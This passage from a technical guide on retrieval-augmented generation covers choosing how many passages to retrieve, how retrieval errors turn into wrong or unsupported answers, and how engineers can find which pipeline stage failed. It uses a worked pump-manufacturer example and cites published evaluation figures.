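Iratni and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from the question how many passages the answer needs, and used this number as k. With dense retrieval on MuSiQue, a set of questions needing two to four passages, exact match was 14.1% with a fixed k of 5 and 12.4% with the predicted k. Even setting k to the true number of passages gave only 12.8%. If a question needs two passages and the search ranks them first and fourth, k = 2 leaves out the one ranked fourth.

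Exact match rose to 15.3% when the classifier predicted how many passages were needed and a language model picked that many from a longer list. On another dataset, MultiHop-RAG, using the predicted number raised exact match from 56.7% to 59.4% even without a language model picking the passages. Knowing how many passages a question needs is therefore most useful when the ranking is already good.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*) train a small network to choose a continuous range of the ranked passages, using only their similarity scores. The network learns from whether the generator answers correctly, so it can adapt to how easily a particular model gets distracted. On the same task, it passed fewer passages to open-weight models than to stronger commercial ones. But a network trained for one generator would probably need retraining for another.

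### From 50 candidates to five passages

Suppose the pump manufacturer's 300 test questions each have one gold passage. The index retrieves 50 candidates, a reranker orders them, and the generator receives the best five. With invented but plausible counts, the gold passage could disappear at three points:

| Point in the process | Gold passage still present | Lost at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search, top 50 | 240 of 300 | 60 |
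| Approximate index, top 50 | 234 | 6 |
| Reranker, top 5 | 204 | 30 |

The generator receives the gold passage for 68% of questions. It may still overlook or misread the passage, so the share of correct, supported answers will be lower. To judge the reranker, the engineer compares the 204 gold passages in the final five with the number in the index's own top five. If that number is 165, the generator receives the gold passage for 39 more questions with reranking than without it, even though 30 gold passages in the candidate list didn't make the final five.

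With perfect recall, the index would return the six passages it missed. If the reranker kept them at the same rate as the others (204 of 234), about five would reach the generator. Giving the generator ten passages instead of five might recover more, because they could include many of the 30 that the reranker ranked too low. Retrieving the 60 passages missing from the exact top 50 would require more candidates, better embeddings or different chunks.

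A reranker also makes errors lower in the search results matter. Missing the 30th neighbour makes no difference at k = 10 without a reranker, but that neighbour could be the gold passage that a reranker would have moved into the top five. The recall check therefore has to cover all 50 candidates.

### A procedure for choosing k

The evidence suggests these starting points for the pump archive, counted after any reranking:

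| Situation | Passages of 300 tokens | Tokens of passages |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, with a reranker that has proved itself on the archive | 5 | 1,500 |
| One fact, no reranker | 10 | 3,000 |
| Several facts, strong generator | 20 to 50 | 6,000 to 15,000 |
| Generator with about 8 billion parameters or fewer | Up to 8 | Up to 2,400 |

The engineer can then refine them on the archive's own questions:

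1. Divide the test questions into those that need one passage, those that need several and those the archive can't answer. Each group needs enough questions for a comparison, so the set may have to grow beyond 300.
2. Set the largest token budget that cost and response time allow. Subtract the instructions, the question and room for the answer, and check that no prompt exceeds the generator's input limit.
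3. Run exact search once and record, for k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, how many questions in each group have all their evidence in the top k. Once this number stops rising, more passages mostly add distractors.
4. Generate answers at each k that fits the budget. Count an answer as a success only if it is correct and the passages in the prompt support it. For unanswerable questions, count abstentions.
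5. Compare the values of k question by question. In each group, take the smallest k whose success rate is not clearly below the best.
6. Add a reranker with 50 candidates and repeat steps 3 to 5. Keep it only if more questions succeed at the same budget, or equally many at a smaller one.
7. If the groups need very different values, try a classifier that chooses between two settings, such as 5 and 20. When it is unsure, it should choose the larger one if the generator copes well with distractors. For comparisons such as "Which pumps have a longer warranty than the P-40?", also try a separate search for each pump.
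8. Replace exact search with the tuned index and confirm the result on questions that played no part in the choice. Repeat the test when the generator changes, since a stronger model may make good use of a list that was too long for the old one.

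## How retrieval errors become wrong answers

Some retrieval errors are easy to notice in the answer and others are not. If the evidence is missing, the generator may say so. If the evidence is out of date, the answer usually reads well and has a citation that fits. Four questions to the pump archive show the main cases:

| Error | Question | Passages in the prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
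| Missing evidence | How long is the warranty on the P-95, a new pump? | Warranty terms of older pumps | Abstention, or a claim that there is no P-95 |
| Partial evidence | Which has the longer warranty, the P-40 or the P-50? | The P-40 terms only | A guess that fills the gap |
| Outdated or false evidence | How long is the warranty on the P-40? | The old datasheet | "24 months", which is faithful but wrong |
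| Near match | How often do the P-40's seals need replacing? | Nine passages on the P-44's seals, one on the P-40's | The P-44's interval, given as the P-40's |

After any of these errors, the model can still answer a question about public facts correctly from what it learned in training, but it is unlikely to do so for questions about the manufacturer's private documents.

### The sufficient-context test

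Joren and colleagues separate retrieval errors from generation errors by checking whether the context is sufficient, meaning that it supports a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. The generator may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a link between them, so "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. If the passages allow two answers, they must also show which one applies. A prompt with both the 24-month datasheet and the 36-month terms is sufficient only if the text shows which is current.

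The team automated the test by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. On 115 difficult question-context pairs, its labels matched the human labels 93% of the time. A much simpler method, checking whether the reference answer appears in the passages, matched them 81% of the time.

On the same 115 pairs, these were the results for four generators (in percent):

| Generator | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
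|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Only 63 pairs had sufficient context and 52 did not, so a single answer changes a percentage by almost 2 points. Still, the effect of insufficient context clearly differed between models: Claude's wrong answers rose from 3% to 37%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Better retrieval could not have prevented the errors on the left of the table, because those passages already had enough information. All four models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

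### Missing evidence

The P-95 has just gone on sale, and its documents are not in the archive yet. The search still returns ten passages, because it returns the nearest ones however far away they are. The generator should reply that these passages don't cover the P-95.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested how 27 models respond when the searched text lacks the answer, using a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The search covered the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, but 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features documented there only later. On average, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer for 17.1% of these 300 questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

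In the remaining cases the models either invented an answer or denied that the thing existed. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, invented a figure of 8. Qwen3 32B, given passages on the older kinds of horse armour, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points. A technician standing next to a P-95 would know that a denial of its existence was wrong, but a program that processes the answer might not.

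Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstaining correctly. The prompt didn't warn that the game might contain newer items. Adding that warning seems worth trying, but the study didn't test it.

This result need not contradict Joren and colleagues, who found that models abstain less with retrieval. They measured abstention across all questions, including many that retrieval had made answerable, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. *DeclineCraft* counts only questions on which abstaining was right.

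Models are more likely to make up answers when prompts are long. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 35 models answered trap questions about documents in the prompt. With 32,000 tokens of text, 17 of them made up answers to more than a quarter of the trap questions, even at each model's best settings. The best model, GLM 4.5, made up answers to 1.2% at that length and 3.2% with 128,000 tokens.

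Sometimes the archive contains the evidence but the search missed it. Abstaining is still right, with wording such as "The passages I found don't give warranty terms for the P-50." "The archive has no warranty terms for the P-50" would be false and could end the technician's search.

### Partial evidence

The prompt for comparing the P-40 and the P-50 contains only the P-40's figure, 36 months. A good answer would give that figure and say that the P-50's is missing.

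*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a generator answering without the evidence it needed. A user asked which of two defendants had received the longer prison sentence, but the generator received the passage on only one of them. It answered that this defendant's four years were longer, even though it added that the context didn't mention the other defendant's sentence, which was eight years.

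A guess between two options is right half the time, so comparisons and yes/no questions make a system with partial evidence look better than it is. Joren and colleagues list both question types among the reasons models answer correctly with insufficient context. In other cases, the passages supply one step of the reasoning and the model fills in the rest from memory.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models had answered correctly and edited the question or the passages to introduce a flaw, such as a missing detail, an ambiguity or a contradiction. A model passed if it declined to answer and named the right kind of flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score with a single document, 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%.

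These scores understate how often the models declined, because declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have. But it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, so whether it declined had little to do with the flaws.

### Outdated or false evidence

The old datasheet passes the sufficient-context test, and nothing in its text gives the generator a reason to abstain.

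Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared this error with missing evidence on the same questions. Each question came with five passages in four versions:

- **Supportive:** all five places held gold passages, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three places held gold passages and two held distractors.
- **Missing:** all five were distractors.
- **Misleading:** one was a gold passage in which a program had replaced the answer with a plausible false one, and four were distractors.

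In a passage about who sang a song, for instance, "Tami Lynn" was replaced with "Anne Archer". A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions, which came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) answered the questions.

When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. With misleading evidence they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct. Stronger checks helped, but made the models abstain on many good passages too:

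| Instruction or check | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident one given without passages | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident answer given without passages | 14.0% | 54.7% |

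Asking a model to reason about sufficiency barely helps because the passages contain enough information to answer the question, even though that information is wrong. The study counts every answer to the misleading version as a failure, but a generator that follows its instructions and reports what the passage says is faithful to it. To do better, the generator needs information from outside that passage. The last two checks take this information from the model's memory, which wouldn't help with a private warranty.

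The pump manufacturer has better information because it knows which documents are current. It can deal with the datasheet before the generator reads it by removing superseded documents from the index, or at least by printing each document's date above its passages.

### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Larger and newer models also follow a false passage if nothing else in the prompt speaks against it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", in front of a question about that fact. The first two columns cover 450 facts and the last two cover 100. The figures are the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

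| Model | False sentence, then question | After the model had already given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The prompt's instruction had by far the largest effect on whether the model followed the passage or its own memory. A typical RAG prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, so it does, whether they are true or false. The model relied more on its memory when it had already given an answer in an earlier turn, and then mostly for well-known facts. GPT-5.5 gave up its earlier answer for 95% of the obscure facts and 71% of the famous ones.

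Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on many questions they had no correct answer for a false document to override. The test also used single invented sentences, mostly about films and books, whereas a real passage surrounds a false claim with text that may or may not fit it. Jeripity Venkata thinks this difference in fit explains why earlier studies disagree. In a 2021 study that swapped names in existing passages, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. They followed the false passage about 96% of the time in a 2024 study that used fluent passages written from scratch.

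A model can also rely on its memory when it should use the retrieved text. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are least likely to change their answers to match the text they are given when a fact changes over time or is in dispute. People often add retrieval to supply such facts. Jeripity Venkata found no link between how often a subject's database entry had been edited and how readily models accepted the text, but nearly all the facts in that test were stable.

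The same conflict affects automatic judges. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's own knowledge may bias its grades. For example, it could mark "36 months" as wrong because an old catalogue in its training data said 24. Giving the judge the reference answer and the passages reduces this risk.

Some current agents resisted slanted evidence in the tests reported in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026). Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent read 45 one-sided documents on each of several tasks, and none of the 18 combinations of agent and task showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests. Several smaller open-weight models were easier to sway. The paper doesn't treat the Codex result as proof of robustness, because sets of five documents measurably affected those agents. It also doesn't show how they would respond to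 a single false figure that nothing contradicts.

### A near match about another entity

Suppose the P-44's seals need replacing every 18 months and the P-40's every 12. Asked about the P-40, the system retrieves ten passages, nine of them about the P-44, and the generator answers "every 18 months" with a citation. No passage supports this claim about the P-40, so the answer is unfaithful as well as wrong. But a reader who checks the citation will find "18 months" in a maintenance table and may not look at the model number.

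When the documents don't contain the answer, a system can base its answer on an irrelevant passage. In an example from *DeclineCraft*, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about a Sulfur Cube, a creature newer than its documents. It correctly abstained at first, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and based its answer on that. In an error collected by Leung and colleagues, a user asked which stock exchange a company was listed on. The documents didn't say, but irrelevant passages that ranked highly mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

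Improving the ranking can make a model more likely to answer when the true evidence is absent. Adding both query rewriting and reranking to hybrid search lowered the rate of correct abstention for all 12 models that Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tested, probably because a passage that matches the question more closely looks more like an answer.

An older experiment shows why a test of abstention needs near matches, which are passages that discuss the subject of a question without answering it. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained a T5 model to abstain by pairing questions with random passages. It then abstained on 98.0% of random passages but only 1.1% of near matches. Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, whose passages are on topic, to the training data raised abstention on near matches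 to 99.9%. T5 is long out of date, but a current system could also pass a test that uses random passages and still fail on near matches. The pump manufacturer's unanswerable questions should therefore go through the real search, which will supply near matches.

In an archive full of model numbers, a simple program can also flag an answer, without a language model, when the question names a model such as the P-40 that appears in neither the cited passage nor its title.

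### How common the errors are

Leung and colleagues sorted errors into 16 types at four stages. Their system answered 3,108 English questions about financial, legal and medical documents, and an automatic judge marked 832 answers as wrong. A program assigned each of these to a stage. The researchers also labelled a sample by hand, confirmed 377 errors, and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong:

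| Stage | Program, 832 errors | People, 377 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 29% | 20% |
| Retrieval | 31% | 43% |
| Reranking | 7% | 12% |
| Generation | 33% | 25% |

Three quarters of the errors began before the generator had read anything, according to the human labels. The program's labels matched the human labels on the stage of only 58% of the errors, so the program's breakdown by type is rough. Its most common types were relevant chunks that the search didn't return (229 errors), chunks cut off from the context that explains them (207) and passages that the generator misread (178). It counted 34 fabrications and 6 failures to abstain. These counts are low partly because an answer that the generator invents when the search misses the evidence is classified as a retrieval error.

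The taxonomy has no separate category for neighbours that an approximate index misses. They would count as missed retrieval, along with everything the embedding model ranks too low.

The researchers then split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, retrieved more chunks, and passed more of them to the generator. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and became more than half of all errors.

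### Commercial products

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three commercial products: the file search services of OpenAI and Google, and CustomGPT.ai. They uploaded the same 1,000 web documents to each, one for every question in a set of short factual questions, and asked every question three times. The documents for 18 questions turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to test whether a product answers without evidence.

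| Product | Generator | Correct | Abstained | Answered without evidence | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 | 6 |

When the products answered, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time. They differed in how they handled questions without evidence. Google's product answered nearly all of these, and 33 of its 53 answers were correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. If it did the same with questions about private contracts, it would probably give made-up answers, although the study didn't test this.

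A citation did not mean that an answer was right. Google's product and CustomGPT.ai gave 134 wrong answers to questions that the documents covered, and nearly all of those answers cited sources.

The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which is a reason for caution, but they published their logs, and OpenAI's product came first on their main score. They later found that their own product, unlike the other two, had not been instructed to decline, yet it declined most often. The larger limitation is that the collection was small, with only one document per question.

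### Deciding when to abstain

How readily a system should abstain depends on what a wrong answer costs. Do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when

p − c(1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, p ≥ c / (c + 1).

The system should answer if it is at least 80% sure when c = 4, or at least 90% sure when c = 9. Google's product had the highest plain accuracy but came second at c = 4 and last at c = 9.

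Applying such a threshold requires an estimate of p. Joren and colleagues train a small logistic regression on two signals, the generator's own stated confidence and the sufficient-context label. Suppose, with invented weights, that

chance of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 2 − 4 × confidence − 1.5 × sufficient,

and "sufficient" is 1 or 0. At a confidence of 0.8, the chance of error is 6% with sufficient context and 23% without. At a confidence of 0.4, it is 25% and 60%. A system that abstains above 30% then declines only when confidence is low and the context is insufficient.

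Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, the method raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, and Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue. The method deliberately allows some answers without sufficient context because many of them are correct, which suits a general assistant. For warranty terms, where a technician has to be able to check the answer, abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient makes more sense.

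Training a model to abstain has unpredictable results. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model with "I don't know" as the answer to a fifth of the examples, and it abstained less than before. In *DeclineCraft*, Trust-Align 3B, another small model trained to abstain, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

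Off-the-shelf models vary just as much. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between sources but needlessly abstained on 26% of the answerable tasks, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. The test altered the answer options, not retrieved passages, so it applies to RAG only indirectly. But it suggests that a high abstention rate may reflect a model's general tendency to abstain more than its ability to detect a missing answer. An engineer who switches generators therefore has to measure abstention again, both on questions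 with evidence in the archive and on questions without it.

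## Finding the stage that failed

The wording of a bad answer is a poor guide to its cause. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which an employee asks how many days of parental leave new staff get, and the chatbot replies that the documents don't contain the answer. The logs show that the generator received a passage with the number of days but didn't use it, though a developer would suspect the search from the reply.

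A more reliable method is to replace one stage with a near-perfect substitute, keep everything else the same and count how many answers change. Zhou and colleagues did this for search in VecDBLens, using exact search as the reference. The same method works for the whole path from document to answer.

### Replacing one stage at a time

Suppose the pump manufacturer now has 1,000 test questions, each with one gold passage. The index fetches 50 candidates and a reranker picks five of them for the prompt. Comparing text positions and logs shows where the gold passages disappear:

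| What happens to the gold passage | Questions | Gold passages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No chunk contains it in full | 30 | 970 |
| Exact search ranks it below 50th place | 150 | 820 |
| The approximate index misses it | 20 | 800 |
| The reranker leaves it out of the prompt | 40 | 760 |

The generator therefore has the evidence for 760 questions and lacks it for 240. Its answers turn out as follows:

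| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (760) | 680 | 80 | 0 |
| Unsupported (240) | 30 | 150 | 60 |
| All (1,000) | 710 | 230 | 60 |

The engineer then makes three substitutions, keeping each one in place for the next run:

1. Replace the approximate index with exact search.
2. Replace the retrieved passages with the gold passages, copied from the original documents.
3. Replace the generator with a stronger one.

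| Set-up | Evidence in the prompt | Supported and right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 760 | 680 | |
| Exact search | 779 | 697 | +17 |
| Gold passages | 1,000 | 895 | +198 |
| Gold passages, stronger generator | 1,000 | 960 | +65 |

The 960 is invented, but the other figures follow from the counts above, assuming the reranker and generator succeed as often with the recovered passages as with the rest. Exact search finds the 20 missing passages, the reranker keeps 19 of them (95%), and the generator correctly answers 17 of those 19 questions (89%).

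The second substitution's gain of 198 comes from repairing chunking, embedding and reranking together, so the position of the gold passage is needed to tell which of them was at fault. Of the 221 questions that still lacked evidence under exact search, the passage ranked outside the top 50 for 150, the reranker dropped it for 41, and it was lost in chunking for 30.

Using only gold passages also removes the distractors, so the generator would probably do better than 895. To measure the distractors' effect, the engineer can keep the retrieved passages and replace only the lowest-ranked one with the missing gold passage. If the gold-only prompt gives clearly better answers than the mixed prompt, distractors are part of the problem, and a smaller k or a better reranker may help. The 40 questions that the stronger generator gets wrong are worth reading by hand, since some of the reference answers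 may be wrong.

### Which repair gains most

The table below shows how many right answers a perfect repair of each stage would add if the other stages stayed the same. Recovered evidence can still be lost at a later stage. For example, 680 of the 820 gold passages in the exact top 50 lead to a right answer, so moving the 150 gold passages outside the top 50 into it would add 150 × 680/820, or about 124, right answers.

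| Repair | Additional supported, right answers |
|---|---|
| Exact search ranks every gold passage in the top 50 | 124 |
| The generator answers every supported question correctly | 80 |
| The reranker keeps every gold passage | 36 |
| Every gold passage fits into a chunk | 21 |
| The index misses nothing | 17 |

The embedding model is the most promising place to start, followed by the generator, although no real embedding model ranks every gold passage in the top 50. If a new one recovered a third of the 150 missed passages, the gain would be 41 answers, about the same as from a generator that made half as many errors. The index offers the smallest gain, but it is the only stage with a perfect substitute. Raising efSearch takes minutes, while changing the embedding model means embedding 10 million chunks again.

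### Right answers that hide a failure

Of the system's answers, 71% are correct, but only 68% are both correct and supported. The difference is the 30 questions that the generator answered correctly from memory. An engineer who reads only the wrong and declined answers will find 210 of the 240 retrieval failures.

Those 30 answers also make repairs look less valuable. If they are spread evenly over the unsupported questions, about 19 belong to the 150 questions whose evidence ranks too low. Perfectly repairing the ranking would then add 124 supported answers but raise the number of right answers by only 107.

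Naveed and colleagues found many such hidden failures in 1,500 runs of five open-source RAG systems. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs, and 202 of these still ended in a correct answer. Not all of the 202 were answers from memory, because a right answer with an unsupported extra claim also counted as faulty. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault before the generator, compared with 65% in the invented case.

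They also planted faults in runs that had worked. Removing the evidence from the search results produced a confirmed retrieval fault in 50 of 60 runs, and 49 of those 50 answers were wrong. In the other ten runs, the remaining passages presumably still contained enough to answer the question. Damaging the query caused far fewer wrong answers. When the program misspelled the key name before embedding, only 3 of 74 answers were wrong, and when it cut off the second half of the query, 16 of 76 were. An odd-looking query in the log is therefore weak evidence of the cause, and the engineer should check whether the search returned the gold passage.

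### RAGExplorer's ordered checks

RAGExplorer, a tool for comparing RAG configurations, assigns each wrong answer to a single cause automatically. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, describe a fixed sequence of checks that ends at the first match:

1. If the answer is correct, stop.
2. If the documents don't contain the answer but the system gave one, record "missing content".
3. If the output breaks the required format, record "wrong format".
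4. If the candidates for reranking contain less than 70% of the gold evidence sentences, record "missed the top ranked documents".
5. If the final prompt contains less than 70% of them, record "not in context".
6. If the prompt contains all of them, record "not extracted", which is an error of the generator.
7. In the remaining cases, a language model decides whether the answer is incomplete, too general or too specific, or impossible to classify.

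For the 1,000 pump questions, these checks would classify about 175 failures as "missed the top ranked documents", 35 as "not in context" and 80 as "not extracted". The 175 include failures from chunking, embedding and the index together, because no check compares the index with exact search. The 30 answers from memory pass the first check, so they aren't counted as failures.

The 70% threshold gives a different result from a 100% threshold only when a question needs at least four pieces of evidence. Tian and colleagues tested the tool on a set of questions about news articles introduced in *MultiHop-RAG* (2024). *MultiHop-RAG* reports that about 42% of these questions need two pieces of evidence, 30% need three and 15% need four. Finding one piece of two gives 50% and two of three gives 67%, so both fail at either threshold. Finding three of four gives 75%, which passes at 70%. If the answer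 is then wrong because the fourth piece is missing, the checks classify a retrieval failure as a problem with the generated answer.

Tian and colleagues chose 70% because systems often answer correctly with part of the evidence. That threshold is reasonable for deciding whether the generator could have done better, but too lenient for testing support.

A different rule can assign the same error to a different stage. Leung and colleagues' program works backwards from the generator, and attributes the error to it if more than half of the gold chunks reached the prompt. If a question needs three gold chunks and only two reach the prompt, RAGExplorer records a retrieval or ranking failure, while Leung and colleagues' program records a generation error. Published shares of "retrieval errors" are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same rule.

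Sorting errors by stage can reveal changes that average scores don't show. In one case study, an expert compared chunks with no overlap to chunks with an overlap of 200. Accuracy and the usual retrieval scores were nearly identical. But without overlap, more of the evidence reached the candidate list, and more of it then ranked too low to reach the prompt. The two effects cancelled out, which suggested adding a reranker to the version without overlap.

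In another case study, an 8-billion-parameter embedding model with a reranker of the same size reached 55% accuracy, while 0.6-billion-parameter versions of both reached 59%. The larger pair left more evidence out of the prompt. The expert attributed this, based on individual questions, to the larger embedding model retrieving more close distractors, which confused the reranker. RAGExplorer lets users test such an explanation by removing a passage and generating the answer again. The test has to be repeated several times with and without the passage, because a generator can give different answers to the same prompt.

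### Live questions without gold passages

Substitution and RAGExplorer's checks need reference answers and marked evidence, which live questions don't have. RAGLog, a program by Naveed and colleagues, uses only the logs to estimate which stage failed. It combines simple rules, embedding similarities and five checks by a small language model. In one of these checks, the model lists the facts needed to answer the question and looks for each one in the retrieved passages, the prompt and the answer.

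RAGLog found 78% of the faulty stages in the 1,500 runs, and 68% of the stages it flagged were faulty. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same language model, found 46%, and 80% of the stages it flagged were faulty. In 202 runs, the answer was right despite a fault, and RAGLog correctly flagged a faulty stage in 144 of them. Each analysis takes about five seconds and costs half a cent, so a company can run it on every question. Language models that saw the reference answers labeled the faulty stages, so these figures measure agreement with better-informed models, not with people.

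RAGLog treats retrieval as one stage, so it can't separate index failures from embedding model failures. To distinguish them, the engineer can run a sample of live questions through exact search, as in the nightly recall check.

### When the system searches several times

An agent that searches repeatedly is harder to diagnose because later queries depend on earlier results. To answer "How long is the warranty on the seals of the pump that replaced the P-40?", the agent has to find the replacement (say the P-50), then the seals it uses, then their warranty. If the first search leads it to the P-44 instead, it will look up the P-44's seals and then their warranty. Both later searches may return the correct results for their queries, but the answer will be about the wrong seals.

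*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the earliest step that went wrong and distinguishes two kinds of failed search. A retriever error occurs when a sensible query doesn't bring back the evidence, and a search error occurs when the query was already misdirected, for example because it named the wrong pump. If the first results clearly named the P-50 and the agent searched for the P-44 anyway, better retrieval would not have helped.

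Their program keeps the steps before the error and repairs the run from there. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a standard search agent, it corrected 21.8% of failed runs on average, compared with 12.2% for starting over. The test used only runs already known to have failed, so a live system would first need a way to recognize failures.

A search that finds nothing isn't necessarily an error. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) accepted a first unsuccessful query as legitimate exploration but marked every repetition of the same query as a fault. In the HotpotQA test described earlier, two thirds of the retries also returned nothing relevant, so failed retries may be common.

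### Planting a fault at a known step

Testing how well diagnosis works requires failures whose true cause is known. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, created such cases for the AgenticRAG-FP benchmark. They took runs that had ended in a correct answer and damaged the search results at one step by removing the passages, replacing them with irrelevant ones, or adding a false or outdated claim. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then continued and chose its own further searches. The questions came from MuSiQue and needed three steps.

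The agent still answered correctly in 484 of 584 damaged runs. For the other 100, several methods had to name the damaged step. The figures show how often they were right:

| Method | Fault at step 1 (43 runs) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the answer | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language-model judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Repair one search, keep the others | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
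| Always name step 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The coverage method checks how many words of the correct final answer appear in each step's passages and picks the first step with too few. This misjudges the early searches in a three-step question, which look for intermediate facts. For example, a perfect first search for the pump that replaced the P-40 has low coverage because it returns nothing about the warranty on the pump's seals. The method picked step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures, which explains both the 0.91 and the zeros, but picking step 1 every time would have scored higher.

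This method simplifies the idea in Doctor-RAG, which uses a diagnosis model, rather than a count of answer words, to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The zeros therefore don't measure how well Doctor-RAG works. A fairer coverage check would give each step its own target, such as "P-50" for the first search.

The other methods did little better than picking one of three steps at random, even when given the correct answer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise warns that language-model judges can be unreliable on long runs. There were few failures, though, and the three columns cover different sets of questions, so they don't show how difficulty changes with depth. Pothuru and colleagues also didn't measure how often a run fails when it resumes without damage, so some of the 100 failures may have had another cause.

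### How later searches hide or repair an early error

A later search can make up for a failed one by finding the missing fact another way. If the first search returns nothing useful, the agent may rephrase the query, or a later search may return a page about seals that mentions which pump replaced the P-40. The final answer is then right, so checking only whether it is correct doesn't reveal that the first search failed.

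Repair was easier in this benchmark than it may be in a real archive. The damage affected only one set of search results and left the documents intact, so a second search could find the true fact. An outdated datasheet in the pump archive would still be there for every search.

If the error isn't repaired, later searches can make it harder to locate. Suppose the first search wrongly led to the P-44, and the engineer corrects that search's results but keeps the later passages. The prompt still contains the warranty for the P-44's seals, so the answer stays wrong and the first search appears not to be the cause. Replacing the last search's results with the correct warranty does fix the answer, so the test wrongly identifies the last search as the cause.

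Letting the agent continue from the repaired step avoids this problem, but it often missed faults at step 2 in a second experiment, where Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in otherwise relevant passages. It identified the fault in 92% of 91 failures when the fault was at step 1, but in only 14% of 51 when it was at step 2. For those step 2 faults, repairing one search and keeping the others succeeded in 59% of cases, and a language-model judge in 49%.

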